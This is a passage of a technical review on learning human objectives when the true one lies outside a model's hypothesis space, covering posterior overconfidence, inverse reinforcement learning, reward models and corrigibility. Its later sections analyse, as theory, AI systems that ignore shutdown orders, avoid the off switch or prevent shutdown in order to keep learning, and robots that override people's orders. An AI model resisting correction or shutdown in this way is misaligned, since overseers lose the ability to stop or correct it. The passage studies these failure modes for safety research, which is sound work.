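Lowering the learning rate does not solve every problem with wrong models, as Grünwald and van Ommen say in their supplementary material. Researchers have also proposed several ways to estimate the rate, with different goals (*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference*, 2025). According to *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), the rate has no meaningful effect on predictions once the sample is moderate to large. That analysis assumes that the posterior is already concentrating, whereas the problem Grünwald and van Ommen describe arises when it fails to concentrate.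 A lower rate can therefore help when the posterior is spread over bad candidates, but it does little once the posterior has settled on the closest wrong one.

### Two equally wrong candidates

Suppose, as before, that the user picks the shorter draft half the time, and that the assistant has two candidates. Candidate A predicts that the user will pick the shorter draft 60 per cent of the time, and candidate B predicts 40 per cent. Both have a divergence of 0.0204, so the user's choices favour neither in the long run. Even so, the candidates' probabilities need not stay near one half.

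Each time the user picks the shorter draft, the odds in favour of A are multiplied by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which adds 0.405 to the log-odds. Each time the user picks the longer draft, the log-odds fall by 0.405. With equal priors, after s choices of the shorter draft and l choices of the longer one:

log-odds of A against B = 0.405 × (s − l)

A candidate's probability exceeds 95 per cent once it leads by eight choices, which brings the log-odds in its favour above 2.94. A user who picks the shorter draft 54 times out of 100 therefore raises A's probability to 96 per cent. About half of all runs of 100 choices are at least this uneven in either direction.

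More evidence makes the problem worse. The typical lead grows with the square root of the number of choices, from about 10 after 100 choices to about 32 after 1,000. With a lead of 32 after 1,000 choices, the user has picked the shorter draft only 51.6 per cent of the time, yet the odds in favour of A are more than 400,000 to one.

The table shows how often one of the two false candidates exceeds 95 per cent probability, with ordinary updating and with a fixed learning rate of 0.4.

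| Choices observed | Ordinary updating (η = 1) | Slower updating (η = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 0% |
| 100 | 48% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 85% |

Slower updating delays the false certainty but does not prevent it.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analysed the same problem with a fair coin and two models that treat it as biased in opposite directions. After a million tosses, each model's posterior probability lies between 1 and 99 per cent in fewer than one dataset in a hundred. They showed more generally that when two equally wrong models make different predictions even with their best-fitting parameters, one model gets almost all the probability in large samples, and each model is favoured in half of the datasets.

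Huggins and Miller (*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, 2020) extend the result to more than two models and to models that are only roughly equally wrong. They add that a model's posterior probability can keep swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 as a dataset grows. So an assistant could be almost certain of A in March and of B in June, even though the user's behaviour had not changed.

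Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause similar trouble. Yang and Zhu also compared a model that gave heads a probability of 0.42 with one that gave it 0.6. The first is closer to the truth, and its posterior eventually approaches 100 per cent, but after 1,000 tosses the second had a posterior above 99 per cent in 14.8 per cent of datasets. At every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses, the second model's posterior exceeded 99 per cent in more than 1 per cent of datasets.

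They were mainly interested in evolutionary trees, because biologists had often found near-certain support for trees that contradicted each other. In one simulation, the candidates included the true tree, but the analysis wrongly assumed that all parts of a DNA sequence change at the same rate. With 10,000 positions in the sequence and a threshold of 1 per cent, the analysis rejected the true tree in 25.0 per cent of datasets and accepted a wrong one in 16.6 per cent. An assistant would be in an equivalent position if its list of candidates included the true intent but its model of how people act on their intents was poor.

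Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in published research. A well-known economics study had compared nine versions of a model of the economy and given one a posterior probability of 99 per cent. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the study's data 1,000 times, some version exceeded 99 per cent in 35 per cent of the resampled datasets, but which version did so varied among five.

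For a standard type of statistical model, they proved that such overconfidence is more likely when the candidates approximate the truth in very different ways, and when the candidates underestimate how variable the data are. Both conditions could plausibly hold when the candidates are intents. A language model that proposes three very different readings of a request covers a wider range of possible intents than one that proposes three similar readings, but if all of them are wrong, its posterior may be less stable. A system with β set too high underestimates how variable people's choices are.

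No user will choose between drafts 1,000 times, but candidates that make stronger predictions need far fewer choices. In the earlier example with β = 1, a user with a page limit picks the shorter draft 88 per cent of the time. If a user writing for a lay reader picks it 12 per cent of the time, a lead of two choices is enough to raise one candidate's probability above 95 per cent. If the user actually picks at random, one of these two candidates would be above 95 per cent after ten choices in about 75 per cent of runs.

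Huggins and Miller propose a remedy called BayesBag, which draws many new datasets at random from the original data, computes a posterior for each and averages the posteriors. If the new datasets are much smaller than the original, but not too small, the average for two equally wrong models approaches one half each. The drawback is slightly less confidence when one of the models is correct. For the user with the drafts, a posterior of one half each would at least stop the assistant from acting as if it were sure. But this posterior would look just like ordinary ambiguity between a page limit and a lay reader, so the assistant might ask which of the two the user means.

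Yang and Zhu accept as legitimate the view that the extreme posteriors are a "user error", because the researcher should have included the true model. But they still think a good method should not be so sensitive to its assumptions. Adding a fair coin to the candidates would solve the coin problem, but an assistant's developer can add the missing intent only if they think of it.

### An experiment that removed the true model

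Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, tested what happens when the correct hypothesis is missing. They compared seven models of how about 2,000 neurons connect in a small region of the mouse brain. From each model they simulated a connectome, a complete map of the connections. They then used a Bayesian method to estimate which model had produced each map, based on six statistics such as how often two neurons connect in both directions. When all seven models were candidates, the method gave essentially all the probability to the right one.

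Klinger and colleagues then removed the right model and ran the method again. Among the other six models, the probability gathered on one or two that resembled the missing one rather than spreading evenly. For example, the method tended to confuse three related models: one with random connections, one in which nearby neurons connect more often, and one that adds local rules to random connections.

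The convergence theorem predicts this result, although Klinger and colleagues used an approximate method and ran this test only once for each model. The result also shows that a confident posterior is little evidence that the right model is on the list, since the probability was concentrated whether or not it was there.

They suggest that the losing models may be more informative. Almost all the models with a posterior of zero were the ones furthest from the truth, so a posterior of zero might be evidence against a model even if the true model is missing. That seems reasonable when some candidates are much further from the truth than others. The inference fails for the two drafts, where B's posterior can fall to almost zero even though B is exactly as close to the truth as A.

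### When the closest candidate is good enough

A false hypothesis can still give the right answer to the question that matters. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a method for estimating how one quantity depends on another can recover the true relationship in the long run, even if it wrongly assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

Grünwald and van Ommen call a task *associated* with a model when the hypothesis with the smallest divergence is also the best one to use for that task. For the linear models they study, associated tasks include predicting with the smallest average squared error and correctly estimating how large that error will be. Minimizing other measures of error, such as absolute error, is not an associated task for these models. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) adds that the closest parameter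 value may have no meaningful interpretation.

The closest candidate is suitable for predicting which draft the user will pick next, because the divergence measures how well a candidate predicts such choices. It may be unsuitable for deciding what to put in the final report. Suppose the user wants confidential material removed and picks the shorter draft 80 per cent of the time, because it usually leaves out the client price list. The page-limit candidate predicts 88 per cent and has a divergence of 0.026, while the lay-reader candidate predicts 12 per cent and has a divergence of 1.22. The posterior therefore moves quickly to the page limit, and the assistant may then write a very short report that includes the price list.

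Divergence also weights each mistake by how often it comes up, not by how much harm it does. Suppose a candidate predicts the user perfectly in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case assigns a probability of only 0.1 to what the user always does. Its divergence is 0.01 × log(10), or about 0.023, nearly the same as that of a candidate that predicts a 60 per cent chance when the true chance is 50 per cent. If the remaining case is the one in which the user refuses to let the price list leave the company, the first candidate's mistake is far more harmful.

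An assistant can therefore reasonably act on the closest candidate when it will face the same kinds of choices it has observed, and when a small prediction error causes the user only a small loss. An assistant that picks a font size from a user's past choices meets both conditions, but one that sends documents to another company may meet neither.

A wrong candidate can even have a divergence of zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart point out that a hypothesis's predictions about events that never occur in the data do not affect the posterior. If every short draft the user has seen also left out the price list, a user with a page limit and a user worried about confidentiality would make the same choices. The page-limit candidate would then predict everything the user had done so far, and more choices of the same kind would never count against it. Only a short draft that included the price list would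 distinguish the two motives.

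## Learning an objective from behaviour when the right one cannot be represented

A robot that learns from demonstrations usually searches a continuous range of objectives instead of a short list. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the standard way to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function that scores what a system does. IRL starts from a person's behaviour and works back to the reward function that would explain it. That function is usually a weighted sum of features:

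R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Each φ (phi) measures one feature, such as how long a route takes, and each weight θ represents how much the person cares about that feature. The program looks for weights that make the demonstrations probable, typically using the Boltzmann model of noisily rational choice. The features therefore define the hypothesis space.

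### What happens to the weights when a feature is missing

Suppose a delivery robot watches someone choose between two routes through a house. The person dislikes every extra minute (weight −1) and dislikes walking past a sleeping baby much more (weight −3). The short route passes the nursery, and the quiet one takes a minute longer. The quiet route scores higher by 3 − 1 = 2, so with β = 1 the person takes it 88 per cent of the time. If the robot's only feature is time, the weight that best fits this behaviour is +2 per minute. The robot infers that the person prefers longer walks, so it will choose slower routes even in a house with no baby.

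The size of the error depends on how the missing feature varies with the others. Suppose the longer route passes the nursery in half of the demonstrations and the shorter route does in the other half. The person then takes the longer route 2 per cent of the time when it passes the nursery and 88 per cent of the time when it does not, or about 45 per cent overall. The robot now infers a weight of −0.20 instead of −1. The sign is right, but the person seems hardly to mind a delay, and most of their behaviour looks random. A robot with a feature for the nursery could recover both weights from these demonstrations.

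Recent robotics work addresses a milder problem, where the robot has the feature but the demonstrations provide little information about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature its own β, which is high if the person's behaviour follows that feature consistently. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses signs like this to have the robot ask about the features it is unsure of. It still assumes a set of candidate features, so the delivery robot would ask about the nursery only if someone had included it in the set.

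### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

Where IRL learns from demonstrations, inverse reward design learns from the reward function a designer wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the weights the designer wrote, w is a candidate for the designer's true weights, and φ̃ is the average total of each feature when a robot follows w̃ in the training environment. The product w · φ̃ measures how good that behaviour is if w is correct. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over w. Calculating it exactly would require planning with every reward function the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

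Inverse Reward Design gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function for a training map that is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5 per cent lava, which Alice never considered. A robot that takes her function literally may drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design infers that the weight on lava made no difference on the training map, so Alice's function is no evidence of how she values lava. It draws sample weights from its posterior and judges each step by the sample that rates it lowest. Some samples give lava a very low reward, so the robot goes around it.

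In the first experiments the robot had a feature that indicated lava, so Alice's true reward was easy to express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this unrealistic and ran a harder version in which each type of terrain produced 50 numbers, like readings from a sensor. Alice fitted her weights to 1,000 readings from dirt, grass and the target. The robot had no lava indicator but still avoided lava, with results close to those of the first experiments. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

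The method therefore does not need anyone to name lava, but some setting of the weights must penalise lava and score the other terrain correctly. With 50 readings per square, such a setting is likely to exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method cannot be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward, and that it would probably fail on a map encoded as red, green and blue values. In their illustrations, for example, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. If these are pure colours, yellow is red plus green, so a weighted sum must give the target the combined score of lava and grass. If lava and grass both score below zero, the target does too, and no weights can express what Alice wants.

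Planning for the worst case also helps only where the candidate objectives disagree. The lava readings were unfamiliar, so the sampled objectives scored them very differently. The delivery robot's candidates all leave out the nursery, so its worst case is no worse there than anywhere else. Where the candidates do disagree, caution has a drawback, because the robot will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, likewise assumes that the true reward belongs to a space over which the robot has a prior.

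### Missing features and superfluous ones

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates the effect of including too few or too many features in a robot's model of a person's reward. In each round, the person orders the robot to take one of ten actions, sometimes mistakenly, and the robot either obeys or takes the action it estimates the person would prefer. The person's reward is a weighted sum of ten features with random values. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would by always obeying.

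With the right features, the robot learns the person's weights from many orders and can then correct a mistaken order. Its advantage over a robot that always obeys grows, and it eventually follows only the orders that are best for the person. If the robot also has irrelevant features, it obeys more than it would with the right set but still reaches the maximum advantage, because it can learn to give the extra features no weight. If it lacks features that matter, it obeys less than it should. Its advantage can even become negative, so the person would be better off with the robot that always obeys.

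The robot disobeys partly because it never follows an order that no weights could make optimal. Suppose three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, one of the outer actions scores at least as high as the middle one. A person who orders the middle action for a reason the robot cannot represent will always look mistaken to the robot. If the robot also represented a third feature that only the middle action had, a large enough weight on it would make the order optimal.

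Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model. This is good advice when the extra features include the missing one and data are plentiful. But their simulated features were independent random numbers, whereas real features often vary together. A robot with many features and only a few demonstrations can explain those demonstrations in many ways that fit only by chance, which is the overfitting that Bobu and colleagues warned about.

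A wrong estimate of how noisy the person is does much less harm in this model. Milli and colleagues prove that it never changes the actions of a robot that picks the weights under which the orders are most probable. If this robot overestimates the noise by a factor of two, its estimated weights double, which leaves the best action the same. The result does not extend to a robot that averages over a posterior, because its prior makes some sizes of weight more probable than others. For both robots, rescaling the weights cannot make up for a missing feature.

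### When the robot is wrong about the person's options

Other errors in the model of the person are more dangerous. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, which has flashy packaging and fewer peanuts, because they never noticed the other pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

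Experiments tested this on simulated maps with lava, where a person demonstrates the best route they can think of. *Regret* is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so negative regret means that being wrong about those options helped.

| Who has the best route among their options | The robot's assumed options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
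| Both | All of the person's and others | −0.04 |
| Both | Some of the person's and others | −0.001 |
| Only the robot | All of the person's and others | 0.228 |
| Only the robot | Some of the person's and others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from rare cases with regret as high as 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers. Suppose a person wants a short route with little lava but can think of only two routes, one of 30 steps with ten squares of lava and one of 32 steps with twelve. They demonstrate the first. If the robot leaves out the second and assumes that the person also considered several short routes with little lava, it infers that the person wants a long walk through as much lava as possible.

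The figures in the first two rows mirror each other because, in both cases, the person gives the same demonstration whether they have the robot's set of options or their own. Swapping the two sets therefore turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if each pair of sets is equally likely to occur in either order.

They suggest that robots should assume a large set of options, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. But in another test, a robot that assumed more options than the simulated person had considered learned a badly wrong objective, with a regret of 0.666. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal.

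The user with the forty-page report could run into the same problem. Suppose they want confidential passages removed but don't know that the assistant can find and remove them. If the assistant assumes they do know, it will treat their silence as evidence that they don't want this, even if its hypothesis space includes that intent.

### Sensitivity to small errors in the model of the person

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred objective. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this for continuous actions in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true weights are very far from the ones the robot infers. The proof constructs this person by making their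 behaviour differ from the model's predictions at exactly the observed actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from the assumption of *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the log-probability of an action, as a function of the weights, has a single peak and curves down from it at a minimum rate. Halving D halves the limit on the error. The experiments used simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too much about immediate rewards, and ten real people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. Throughout, better models of these people led to more accurate objectives.

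Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when the inferred reward function will still lead to the right behaviour. A robot that assumes people always act optimally is not guaranteed to infer such a reward function if that assumption is wrong in any way. The Boltzmann model is more robust, because it still identifies the best behaviour if the person's most likely action in each situation is the best one. But none of the standard models tolerates an error in the *discount rate*, which is how much less people value later rewards, or in the robot's beliefs about how actions change the world.

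The 2023 analysis could not distinguish small mistakes from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their scale runs from 0, for two reward functions that rank all behaviour the same way, to 1. They show that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount rate can produce an error of 0.5, which means the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

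The reason is that very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. We can assign any number Φ(s) to each situation s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ (gamma) is the discount rate. Over a whole journey these additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends on the starting point, so the person acts as before. But if the person's discount rate is 0.99 and the robot assumes 0.98, 0.01 × Φ(s′) is left over at every step. Φ can be as large as we like. Where it is 1,000, the remainder is 10, which may outweigh everything the person cares about.

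Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of Hong and colleagues' work. First, the distance between two sets of weights can be misleading, since a reward function with tiny weights is very close to its own negative, which rewards the opposite behaviour. Second, more than one reward function usually ties for the best fit to the data, a possibility that Hong and colleagues rule out by assumption. Third, it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

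The theorems do not contradict each other, because one side limits the average error under favourable conditions and the other shows what no method can guarantee. The experiments also favour the optimistic side, because the robot had to learn only one number, such as the position of a landing pad, so two different objectives were unlikely to explain the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate's worst cases need a much larger space of reward functions. They note that a smaller space might exclude those cases, but designers would then have to ensure that it still contained the true reward. Anyone who follows Milli and colleagues' advice therefore faces an awkward trade-off, since a richer model is less likely to leave out what the person wants, but errors in the model of the person can then do more harm.

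The choice-set experiments and the results of Hong and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate assume the true objective is in the hypothesis space. If a feature is also missing, the two kinds of error can combine.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models learn objectives from people's choices too. They show annotators two or more responses to a request, record which one each annotator prefers, and train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores responses, to predict these choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They usually model the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options.

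A network that reads the whole response doesn't need anyone to list features for it, but it can still miss some of what people respond to. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that numerical summaries of the text were not enough to predict preferences well, and that adding several explicit features together helped far more than adding any one of them. A richer model helps here, as Milli and colleagues would expect.

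A reward model can favour the option with the lower average reward when it lacks information about the annotators. Suppose people ask for directions, and 60 per cent of them prefer a short route with stairs to a longer one without, by 3 units of reward. The other 40 per cent can't manage stairs and prefer the step-free route by 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks the stairs 95 per cent of the time and the second almost never, so the stairs win about 57 per cent of all comparisons. A reward model trained only on the pooled choices scores the stairs higher, even though their average reward relative to the step-free route is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2.

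More data would not correct this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can express any function, this kind of training ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. *AllotNet* (2026), a study of decisions about humanitarian aid, points out that Borda count can rank an option first even if it harms a minority. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, no method can reliably learn to rank responses by average reward without information about the annotators.

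A preference can also be missing because none of the responses expressed it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that comparisons give annotators no way to say what they would have wanted instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) likens this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

One study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday requests. The models' English responses matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model wrote four responses to a request independently, on average only 15 per cent of these sets included a response that expressed traditional values, such as religious belief. Asking a model to write four responses together that represented diverse values raised this to 60 per cent.

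The difference carried over to training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses according to a given set of values and trained two Llama models on the labels. Training on independently written responses, even ones from 21 different models, hardly improved how well the Llama models expressed those values. The models trained on the deliberately varied responses beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Information about these values was already present in the Llama models, but the earlier data contained too few comparisons that involved them. Alice's training map had the same gap, since her view of lava could not be inferred from it. Inverse reward design represents such a gap as uncertainty, whereas an ordinary reward model gives a single score whether or not the data support it.

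Several proposals replace the single reward model with a more flexible one. *MiCRo* (2025) combines reward models for different groups and weights them according to the request. *AllotNet* chooses among several sets of weights using recorded facts about the situation. Neither can take account of a circumstance that appears in neither the request nor the records, such as the user being unable to climb stairs.

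*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) represents each person as a weighted combination of a few basic reward functions, so adding someone new requires only a new set of weights. Simulated people from different periods then vote on what an AI system should say, and new members join as values change. In a small test, the inferred rewards ranked 86 to 91 per cent of response pairs in the same order as the simulated people did. But both the simulated people and the reward functions were built from the same six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

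Freedman also proves a limit on how far the voters' values can drift from the population's. In the proof, Freedman represents each member of the population by the combination of basic functions closest to their true reward, so anything outside those functions does not count as error. If people came to care mainly about privacy, the system would represent this as some mixture of the six concerns, and the measured drift could stay small.

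## Deference and safety guarantees when the true objective has zero prior

A system with the wrong objective does less damage if people can stop it. Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it accepts correction, which includes shutting down when asked and not interfering with its off switch. One proposal is to make the system uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to let them overrule it. This argument and several related safety guarantees require the system to give the true objective a prior probability above zero.

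### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that has an action in mind but doesn't know how much it is worth to a person. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let being switched off be worth 0. If the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best option, is:

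gain = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)

E is an average under the robot's beliefs. The first quantity is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse for the robot than switching off or acting at once. It is better than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

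Suppose the assistant with the forty-page report is about to email a shortened version to the other company. It believes that sending the email is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Sending it at once is therefore worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking the user first is worth 8 on average, because the user will stop the email in the bad cases.

Now suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities: a page limit, under which sending the report is worth 10, and a lay reader, under which it is worth 6. If these are equally likely, the average value is 8 whether or not the assistant asks first, so it gains nothing by asking. If it also thinks that users mistakenly block 5 per cent of good actions, asking is worth only 7.6, so it sends the report without asking. The assistant is uncertain about the user's intent, but both candidates favour sending.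 It does not consider the worry about the client price list, which might make sending the report worth −1,000.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive the gain for people who make mistakes, assuming that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and the incentive to wait weakens, even if μ is wrong. Sometimes the robot should not wait. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has a clear task, and the toddler cannot competently correct it.

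Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which a robot has less reason to defer to an irrational person if it is too certain and is of little use if it is too uncertain.

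### What the off-switch result assumes

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The robot tries to maximise the person's utility.** *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI system to do this is itself a difficult open problem.
- **The person's decisions reflect what is good for them.** If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, it would give the robot no information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that behaviour cannot reveal both what people want and how rational they are without further assumptions.
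- **The robot's beliefs match the true distribution of U.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.
- **The robot can learn about U only from the person's decision.** With other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

The model also assumes that the person has a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. If someone's values have no common scale, no utility function can represent them, so a broader prior over utility functions would not help.

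Recent assistance games have very large hypothesis spaces. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in the video game Minecraft and allows for more than 10^400 possible goals. Handling that many goals is an impressive computational feat, but a space this large can still omit what the user wants. Combining a few building choices can produce a huge number of goals, none of which represents a wish to finish before dark.

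### Carey's faulty reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is another name for assistance games. In Carey's example, a person advises an AI system that must choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which.

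There is a 10 per cent chance that the system's reward function contains a sign error. A faulty system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action, so it takes the risk whatever the person advises. When θ is 1, the true value of −50 is not among the possibilities it considers. This combination occurs in 5 per cent of cases:

0.10 × 0.50 × (−50) = −2.5

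No outcome is worth more than 2, so no advice can make the average positive. Even if every other case went perfectly, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the system has started on the risky path. The order makes no difference, because a faulty system expects at least 2 from carrying on. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey shutdown orders, the person can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the system starts on the risky path anyway. A working system then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0:

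0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The hard-coded rule fails if the system can avoid the situation in which a person can press the button. A faulty system that knows about the rule will do so, and the loss of 2.5 returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a working system would then shut down too and achieve nothing. Carey also tries setting the shutdown reward to exactly what the system would have expected to receive by continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the system's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as reusing the button's hardware.

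The payoffs are invented, and the average would be positive if the fault were rarer. With these payoffs, a person who gives good advice gains on average if fewer than about 6 per cent of systems are faulty, even without an off switch. But a faulty system ignores the shutdown order however rare the fault is, and an off switch is meant for faulty systems.

Checking the robot's model against the person's orders may not reveal the fault. Milli and colleagues suggested that a robot follow orders for a trial period and keep deferring if its model predicts them badly. Carey imagines a robot that treats a better action and a worse one as the same. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the worse action. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains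 serious errors.

### The problem of updated deference

A system without programming errors may also stop deferring once it can learn what it needs in another way. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this argument, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a deliberately absurd example. An AI system has three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. People really want something else, which we can call V.

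The system starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and reaches for the off switch, so the system rules out blue. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to making only the right product and 0 to making only the wrong one, and expects that people would achieve 0.6 by the same standard if they switched it off and pursued their own goals.

| Option | Value expected by the system | Value under V |
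|---|---|---|
| Choose red paperclips or yellow staples at random | 0.5 | None |
| Make half of each | 0.5 | None |
| Allow the shutdown | 0.6 | Whatever people achieve themselves |
| Prevent the shutdown, find out which theory is right, then act on it | Nearly 1 | None |

Without the last option, the system would allow the shutdown, as the off-switch result predicts. With it, the system prevents the shutdown, asks whether people prefer red paperclips or yellow staples, and fills the world with whichever they prefer. Because it can foresee that it will learn the answer, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it learns it.

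Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't help. If the system could never find out which objective was right, it would maximise the average of the remaining objectives, as though that average were a fixed goal. If people's behaviour gave it no information about the right objective, it would also have no reason to expect better results from deferring to them.

The outcome depends heavily on V being missing from the prior. If people really did want red paperclips, the system would still avoid the shutdown while it learned this, but if its beliefs were accurate, avoiding the shutdown would give people more of what they wanted. One can therefore argue that updated deference combines two other problems, a prior that excludes the truth and the practical difficulty of building powerful systems whose beliefs stay accurate, rather than being a separate problem.

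That argument is sound, but it doesn't provide what many people want from corrigibility. They want an off switch because they doubt that anyone can write down a prior that includes human values, or that behaviour provides enough evidence to identify them. If the prior is good and the evidence is sufficient, we hardly need the switch. Uncertainty could still be useful while a system has a lot left to learn, if people can improve its prior in the meantime.

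*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a disagreement about this between Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell objected that a system could become certain of such a terrible objective only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except coloured stationery. He added that even if the prior excluded the true objective, it might include one so close that maximising it would give people 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, which would probably still be far more than they could achieve on their own.

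Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values after using all the evidence worth collecting. Even a rule that found the right values would produce a system that acts well on its own authority, rather than one that lets people change it. The article concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human utility that no one can correct.

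Russell measures the error in an objective by how much utility people lose, so his near miss is harmless by definition. Designers usually have to judge an objective by how well it matches people's choices, and a close match can still include a rare but harmful mistake. In Skalse and Abate's discount rate example, a tiny modelling mistake leads to an almost unrelated reward function, which also suggests that the loss may not be small when the error in the model is.

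### Bounding harm with the most cautious plausible theory

Another approach keeps the inferred objective but adds a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an action if it is too likely to cause harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how to limit the probability of harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. Averaging the theories' predictions could hide a danger that only the true theory predicts. Relying on the worst prediction of any theory would be safe but might block nearly every action. They therefore looked for a theory that is cautious but still plausible.

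If the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory and selects the theory with the largest product.

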